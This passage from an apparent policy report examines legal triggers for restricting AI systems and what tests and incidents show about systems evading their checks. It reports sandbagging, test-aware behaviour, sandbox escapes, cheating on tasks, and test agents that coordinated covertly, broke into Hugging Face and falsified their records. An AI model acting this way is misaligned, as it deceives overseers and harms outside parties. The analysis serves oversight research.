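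The gap will probably widen as algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which is within the range that Barnett cites. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take less than 10^25 in about 15 months, below both the EU's threshold and California's.

A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that nobody is worried about. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They found that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a much steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. Because this threshold would rise with the largest run, however, it would miss even more of the efficient models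 that Kaplan describes.

Training compute, like any measure of the model alone, also doesn't reflect the checks around the model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend that regulators update compute thresholds over time and add other metrics, which is sensible if compute is used only to choose which models to examine more closely.

Limiting compute may still help slow AI development as a whole. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments even if its final training runs are small. This is a reason to restrict companies' chips, but it doesn't help a regulator identify which finished model could defeat its checks.

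### Definitions of harm that mention loss of control

California's SB 53 also defines the "catastrophic risk" that developers have to assess as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The law lists three ways this could happen: a model could give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or end up "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

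This is close to subversion as the term is used here, but it also requires a minimum amount of harm. An agent that fools one reviewer and inserts a harmless joke in the code does not qualify. The law does not specify a probability, and "material" is about as vague as "plausible" in Anthropic's policy.

SB 53 comes closest to addressing subversion in its list of incidents that developers must report. One is a model using deception to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. The developer normally has 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Behaviour in a test designed to provoke deception does not count, so developers don't have to report every experiment that elicits it, but this also excludes most of the early evidence.

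The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", including harm from a model acting with "no meaningful human intervention". The ban was preventive, because a court could have applied its standard before any harm occurred. The governor signed the bill that December on condition of amendments, which removed the ban and brought the definitions close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once the law takes effect in January 2027.

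The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The possible sources it lists for this risk include "evasion of human oversight", deception and self-replication. Signatories must set levels of risk in advance, with a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code requires more than SB 53, since a company that finds the risk unacceptable has to stop. But the company still makes the initial judgement, as it does under its own policy.

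These definitions fit subversion much better than compute does, but nobody outside the company has to decide before a model's release whether it meets them.

### Bans on particular uses

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some uses of AI whatever the system's capability. The banned uses include social scoring, untargeted scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools (except for medical or safety reasons), and predicting from a profile alone that a person will commit a crime. These bans have applied since February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

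A scoring system as simple as a spreadsheet is just as illegal as a sophisticated one, whether or not it threatens human oversight. This makes sense because the harm comes from how people use the system. For example, an employer who uses AI to read workers' emotions invades their privacy even if the employer can switch the system off at any time.

The part of Article 5 most relevant to subversion is its ban on systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or deliberately manipulative ones, to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A system that manipulated its own overseers might fall under this ban. But Article 5 does not cover the coding agents discussed earlier in the report, because writing software is a legal use. Banning specific uses works well against known abuses, but it is a very poor way to find systems that might escape control.

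### The executive order and the withdrawal of two Claude models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. The order tells officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model", according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Tech Policy Press reports that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days. Both versions rule out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

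This is a capability threshold, and hacking ability is reasonable to measure if the worry is subversion. But the threshold is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly.

Ten days later, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered any transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

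The government did not publish the letter at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relies on Anthropic's description of it. According to Anthropic, the letter cited "national security authorities" and the concern was about reported jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to ignore its safety training, for instance by disguising a forbidden request.

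The stated grounds therefore concerned people defeating a model's safeguards to misuse it. A jailbroken model that helps a hacker has not subverted oversight on its own. Limits on foreign access would also do little about a model that could subvert oversight, because a system capable of escaping its developer is just as dangerous when Americans use it.

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It is hard to say what had changed. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* credits additional safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances persuaded officials. According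 to S&P Global (2026), a senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

OpenAI faced a similar but milder intervention. DW reports that the government asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The episode is evidence both for and against letting officials act on their own. Officials got two models withdrawn almost immediately, faster than any court would have. But they didn't publish their reasons, and nobody outside the government could have shown it if they were wrong.

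### A court order or an emergency order

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control.

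The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal court. The draft, as quoted in Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, requires the court to decide "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who examine the model. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model unrestricted. Under the expected-loss rule, this means the judge would have to count B, the burden of the restriction, but would not have to count the loss it would prevent.

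The main bill already before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July with other members of both parties. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* gives its definition of catastrophic risk, which has the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The two proposals differ mainly in who decides and how quickly:

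| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for stopping a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent catastrophic risk from one of three sources |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | A federal court, after Commerce petitions it |
| What the order can stop | Development or deployment | Release or use |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence | Register and certify themselves |
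| State laws | Overrides some | Overrides some, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

According to BillTrack50's summary, the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can apply to development as well as deployment. This matters for subversion because a model can tamper with its developer's systems long before any customer uses it. Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security and with ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research.

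The evaluators matter too, since they may be the government's only source of information from inside an AI company. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price, which could make their audits less thorough even if they report every result honestly.

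Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a defence of the rest by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compares the procedure to how American courts handle urgent workplace dangers, and says the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If he is right, the government could presumably still do what it did in June.

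The draft is also narrower than Anthropic's earlier proposal. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would have applied from 10^25 operations, to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, and that it listed AI-accelerated AI development as a fourth catastrophic risk. The draft does not include that risk among its grounds for blocking a model.

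### When imminence comes too late

The differences between the triggers are easier to see with the three hypothetical coding agents:

| Trigger | Hostile but weak | Capable, well contained | Capable, weakly contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Probably not | Probably | Probably |
| California's incident report | Probably not | No | Only after it deceives its developer |
| The EU's banned uses | No | No | No |
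| The executive order's hacking test | No | Probably | Probably |
| Imminent catastrophic risk | No | No | If somebody can show that disaster is near |

Imminence is the only one of these triggers that can treat the two capable agents differently before either misbehaves. It depends on what is about to happen, so firewalls and careful reviewers affect whether it is met. In this way it is a strict version of the prospect rule. It also protects developers from officials who have vague fears or favour certain companies, much as *Brandenburg* protects speakers.

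Any imminence standard fails if evidence of a coming disaster appears too late for the legal procedure to finish. Suppose, using invented figures, that this evidence typically appears 30 days beforehand. An evaluator takes three days to report it, Commerce takes 14 to prepare its case and the court takes 28 to decide. The order arrives after 45 days, which is 15 days too late. If a judge could grant a temporary order in two days, it would arrive on day 19. An official who could act alone within two days of the report would stop the model on day 5.

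Fast progress makes this worse by shortening the warning time. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A court that relies on a six-month-old assessment may be judging a model that the developer has already replaced. A safety margin would help, but a strict reading of "imminent" would not allow one.

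Mowshowitz also rejects the comparison with workplace hazards. He argues that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, and that even American workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer has been told. He wants the government to use a formal procedure to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, with the developer able to challenge the action quickly in court.

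A ten-day pause, with a judge reviewing each extension, seems the best of the available designs. It harms a developer far less than a permanent ban, so weaker evidence can justify it, and the judge could demand stronger evidence for every extension. Officials could act as quickly as they could in June, but they would have to defend their reasons within days. They might still use the threat of a pause to extract other concessions from a company, and a court would never see those threats.

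Another option is to restrict the pace of development instead of waiting for a dangerous model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since published new principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they include evaluators with employee-like access and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without people. A speed limit could apply without proof that any one model is about to escape, but it would need a measure of speed. The dispute over perplexity suggests that companies are some way from agreeing on one.

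### What experts want from a threshold

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The experts came mostly from the OECD's network of AI specialists and from leading research institutions. Schuett and colleagues caution that the questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

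The experts most strongly supported the statement that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, which averaged 1.56. They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof through frequent updates (1.47) and enforceable by governments (1.46). They gave less support to the statement that thresholds should be at least partly quantitative (0.62).

No existing trigger does well on all three criteria of being verifiable, enforceable and slow to go out of date. A compute threshold can be verified and enforced, but it goes out of date within a year or two. Officials could update the executive order's hacking test as often as they like, but outsiders can't verify a classified score, and the test can't be enforced because it is part of a voluntary framework. An imminence standard never goes out of date, because it refers to the danger itself, but whether anyone can verify that it has been met depends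 on the evidence evaluators can get.

The experts agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable (1.20). They barely agreed that compute thresholds should exist (0.28), compared with 1.13 for capability thresholds and 1.07 for risk thresholds. There was more support for using compute to select models for further scrutiny (0.68), though experts from private companies were slightly opposed (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79). Companies would have to pay for the scrutiny, which may partly explain their scepticism.

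The experts were equally wary of letting companies set thresholds. Of all 98 statements, the one that companies alone should set them had the least support (−1.43), and most respondents expected companies to play down risks to stay under a limit (1.44). They preferred panels that include governments, companies, academics and the people affected, with accredited third parties checking the results.

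The experts were much less sure what should happen once a system crosses a line. Most agreed that a company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49). The average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding a threshold should automatically prevent deployment, mainly because the experts did not trust current methods of estimating the risk. They were more willing to support a pause for red lines, meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.27). Schuett and colleagues cite a statement by Western and Chinese scientists in which one red line is a system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other red lines.

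## What tests can show about a system's ability to defeat its checks

If a system gets past a check during a test, it is clearly able to get past that check. A test in which the system fails to do so is much harder to interpret, but a developer needs that result to say that the system is still below a capability threshold.

### The inability argument

The developer argues, roughly, that if the system could not defeat its checks when testers gave it every help they could, it could not defeat them in use, where it will get less help. Engineers reason in much the same way when they test a new bridge by parking a row of loaded lorries on it, but testers of an AI system also have to consider whether it was trying.

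The argument has four premises:

1. The system made its full effort.
2. The testers drew out everything it can do, which researchers call elicitation.
3. The tasks were realistic, so that success in use would not be easier than success in the test.
4. The system will not become much more capable before the next test.

If one of these is false, the system may still be harmless, but the tests no longer show it.

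### Effort and elicitation

A system is "sandbagging" when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on this in December 2025. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, says that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet of them doing so spontaneously. That lack of evidence is mildly reassuring about the models of a year ago.

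The same month, AISI published an "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging. In such a game, one side knows which models are holding back and can score the other side's guesses, but nobody has this information for a newly trained model.

A model may also make no effort because it learned in training to refuse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes one of AISI's latest tests, in which researchers told models to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out without triggering an alert 45% of the time.

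If the model refused equally often in every sandbox, a tester who counted refusals as failures would have recorded a success rate of 0.36 × 0.45, or about 16%. That would badly underestimate what the model could do for a user who got around the refusals. Even the 45% may be inaccurate, since the model may have refused some kinds of run more often than others.

Good elicitation means switching off safeguards that block requests, supplying useful tools and allowing many attempts. The number of attempts matters because a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will probably succeed at least once in 20.

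Scores can also overstate ability. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, checked 1,518 runs of 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. When the models weren't told not to cheat, 37.1% of their passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The lower figure is the better measure of how well these models can hack. The difference is at least as relevant to the risk of subversion, because it consists of cases in which a model got round its testers' rules.

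Kouremetis then added a detailed warning that listed the forbidden behaviour and said that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under instructions of this kind than without them. Because a few sentences of prompting can change results this much, the result of a test that uses a single prompt may depend as much on the prompt as on the model.

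### Realistic tasks

A task can be unrealistic because it is broken. In one of its hacking tests, AISI accidentally set up a task that was impossible to solve. A model's failure on such a task is not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

The difficulty is usually that realism makes tests dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access to mirror the tools a real attacker would have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that in nine of 43 runs, a Claude model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work. This was the right decision, but a model that fails without internet access might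 succeed with it.

Developers sometimes complain that tests make a model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discusses four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is a fair point about propensity, but it has no bearing on capability, since a model that can break into a computer keeps that ability when nobody asks it to use it.

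A test also covers only the checks that were present. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company offers one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations have to apply to use it. If Fable's safeguards stop every attack in a test, that result does not apply to Mythos.

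Stix and colleagues think the role of capabilities and propensities in loss of control is so poorly understood that they base their advice instead on where people use a system, what it can access and what it has permission to do. This approach is sensible for a company deciding how to run a coding agent today. But it can't fully replace testing, because how tightly to limit an agent depends on what the agent could do with each extra permission.

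### Gains before the next test

A safety margin that assumes ability grows smoothly may be too small if ability jumps. Taylor and colleagues measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. The best earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve ones that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技.

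If a developer had set a trigger for this skill at a quarter of the danger level, a model at the trigger could improve fourfold before reaching that level. A model just below the trigger that improved by the same factor, almost seven, would have passed the danger level before the next test. The skill matters for oversight because many monitors read a model's written reasoning and can check only what the model writes.

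Some tests understate growth in ability because scores are already near the maximum. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the 1,829 known security flaws in Anthropic's benchmark, while the company's Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. The scores differ by only about eight points, but Mythos 5.2 missed almost half as many flaws as Opus 5.5, 10.4% compared with 18.7%. The article also quotes an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, who found that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in searches for new flaws.

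The developer also needs to say in advance what result would count as crossing the threshold. Otherwise, it can describe almost any score as falling short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's threshold decisions as "a function of vibes", though he thinks it usually decides well and tentatively agrees that the risk of misalignment is low. On biology, he asks what higher score would have triggered the next threshold. He also doubts that this way of testing will catch a sudden change in ability before it happens.

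### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose that all four premises hold and that a coding agent goes through 3,000 independent tests without once getting past its checks. Call getting past them a breach. The true breach rate could still be above zero, since an agent that breaches its checks one time in 10,000 would usually produce 3,000 clean results. If the true rate is r, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance falls to 5%:

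(1 − r)^n = 0.05

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests the bound is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. That sounds low, but it is compatible with up to 1,000 breaches in a million uses:

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on breach rate | Breaches this allows in a million uses |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
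| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is the highest breach rate that is reasonably consistent with the results, and the real rate may be far lower or even zero. But to rule out a rate above one breach in a million uses with this method, a developer needs three million tests without a breach. If each test takes an hour on one machine, that is about 340 years of machine time.

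Tests are often less independent than they look. Testers might write 100 scenarios and run each 30 times, for 3,000 runs. If an agent always does the same thing in the same scenario, they effectively have only 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. Agents vary somewhat from run to run, so the actual bound lies between these figures. New scenarios are more informative than repeats, but they take more work.

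The formula also assumes that somebody notices every breach. If scorers notice only half of them, the bound doubles to about 0.2%. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the program it uses to detect cheating may miss some. Anthropic also missed an incident when it first searched for break-ins like those described above. It found three in about 141,000 transcripts, but the search left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

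### When the system suspects a test

The 3/n bound describes how often a system breaches its checks under test conditions. It applies to ordinary use only if the system behaves the same way there. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Repeating the laboratory test, even thousands of times, would not have shown that the cars polluted far more on the road.

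AI models now often consider whether they are in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This could raise the upper bound on the breach rate. Suppose a model considers the possibility in 96% of 3,000 tests and always behaves perfectly when it does. Only the other 120 tests show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If those are also clean, the upper bound on its breach rate when it suspects nothing is about 2.5%, or 25,000 breaches in a million such uses.

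That calculation is deliberately pessimistic. A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. Suspicion is also harmless if the model is just as suspicious during real work, because any good behaviour the suspicion causes in tests will also appear in use. The bound no longer holds if the model can tell tests from real work and behaves differently as a result.

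In Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed. If awareness mostly made the model more careful, the audits underestimate bad behaviour in real use. Running the same tasks with the model's suspicion raised and lowered would help to show whether it did.

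When OpenAI told its agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less reasoning, according to 凤凰网科技. Tests with an announced monitor are therefore a poor guide to what an agent would do without one. On the other hand, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, built simulated copies of a test in which an earlier Claude model had tried to attack real people. In these copies, as in the original test, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

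Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seemed to think the situation was not real. This is sensible because a model that misjudges what is real in a test can make the same mistake in use. A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens the evidence from good behaviour much more than the evidence from bad behaviour.

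### Claude Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

In one of its November tests, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is much too large to be chance, but even with 1,000 scenarios per model, chance alone would often produce a gap like the one between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

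These figures mainly measure whether a model chose to escape, because Anthropic had left the sandbox weak. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) accordingly describes a lower "tendency" to escape. The result can support an argument that the model wouldn't subvert its checks, but not an argument that it couldn't.

AISI's sandbox test, by contrast, measures capability. Researchers told the models to escape the sandbox, excluded refusals and counted how often the remaining attempts succeeded without an alert. Mythos 5.2 succeeded 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT, whose developer it has not named, reached 32%. These figures come from the weakest sandbox, where the monitor looked only at the models' actions. The monitor still caught nearly every escape that required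 the most complicated steps. The tested version of Mythos 5.2 also had its safeguards switched off.

Mythos 5.2 therefore seems much less inclined than Mythos 5 to leave a sandbox, but better at leaving one than the earlier models AISI tested. If both results held in real use, the roughly twelvefold fall in tendency would outweigh the threefold rise in ability. But the evidence about tendency is less robust, because a low tendency reduces the risk only if it persists when the model believes it is not being tested. The model has the ability whether or not it suspects a test, and someone who got around its refusals could direct that ability.

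Anthropic says the model's behaviour in the real world is harder to predict because it often suspects it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI about why newer Claude models have behaved better than Mythos 5. One explanation is better training, and the other is that the newer models recognise evaluations. Both could be true, but the distinction matters for decisions about restrictions because only the improvement from training would carry over to real-world use.

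### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the design. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of every variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

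Gray Swan averages the share of runs with cheating over the 25 scenarios. It has published results for 20 models, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives several of the figures below:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
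| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

This test measures propensity, and it is useful because an outside company ran it on rival models under the same conditions. Gray Swan keeps its tasks private so that developers don't train on them. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance. The gap between 0.8% and 4.1% is less certain, because with only 25 scenarios a few unusual ones can move the average. The models may also have suspected that they were being tested.

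Most of this cheating falls far short of subverting oversight. An agent that deletes somebody else's file to finish a job has broken a rule, but its owners can still see what happened and stop it. Still, a high rate of cheating suggests that an agent gives little weight to limits that get in its way, and some of those limits will be checks on the agent itself.

The ranking also doesn't order the models by how likely they are to subvert oversight, because it is based on how often agents cheat and not on how well they would hide it. If two agents each did a million tasks and cheated at the highest and lowest rates in the table, they would cheat 628,000 and 8,000 times. If reviewers caught 99% of the first agent's clumsy cheating but only half of the second's, they would miss 6,280 cases from the first and 4,000 from the second. These detection rates are invented, but they show how skill at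 concealment could close most of a large gap in cheating rates.

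## What incidents and outside reviews show about systems in use

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to break in, and they had to get past some of OpenAI's real checks to do it. That makes the incident more direct evidence about subversion than a simulated escape would be. But the agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get, which limits what the incident shows about ordinary use.

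### The attack on Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone, without internet access.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

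The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Many had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without doing the hacking. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check how they got the flags, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it.

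OpenAI had never turned on that check. The attack gained the agents nothing, because they could have earned full marks days earlier by submitting the flags they already had.

METR examined 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but also that it might help the group. A few agents refused. OpenAI describes one that held back because it had no authority to harm a real company's systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Tests that measure propensity one agent at a time could easily miss this kind of influence.

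Some agents also falsified the records of what they were doing. METR found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records it examined, all from small trials. The reasoning METR saw was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but much less so about oversight, because human investigators rely on the same records.

### How OpenAI found out

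Many of the attacking agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day and announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

Agents then turned to OpenAI's internal research computers. On 19 July, a security alert about this activity led the company to investigate and begin stopping the tests. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The first message on the board was posted on 8 July, so the agents had been coordinating for eleven days before OpenAI understood that something was seriously wrong.

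There were earlier signs in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy agent activity crashed a shared software service. The security team rebuilt the service, which happened to erase an earlier message board, and the company restarted its tests. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the board or understand its significance. The internal team had caught the behavior in May, but this made no difference because the right people did not act on it.

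### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model and began isolating its test environments more thoroughly. Whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation, an automated system must now monitor the model's written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, instead of trying ever riskier ways to complete it.

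On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a broader pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

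The August measures mostly followed the harm rule, because OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked another company. It was also responding to the hacking ability of its forthcoming Astra model. The September pause was closer to the prospect rule, because OpenAI stopped work when a model had got past one check but its access was still limited. OpenAI chose both pauses and decided when each would end, and no outside body could have ordered them.

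### An alignment failure or a security failure

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two opposing reactions to the incident. Many AI safety researchers see it as a warning about alignment and expect the problem to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Many security practitioners see it as a company's failure to take basic precautions, not as a new milestone in what AI can do.

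The best evidence for the alignment reading comes from the research model's training. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour, so the agents had already learned to look for weaknesses and did not find one merely by chance.

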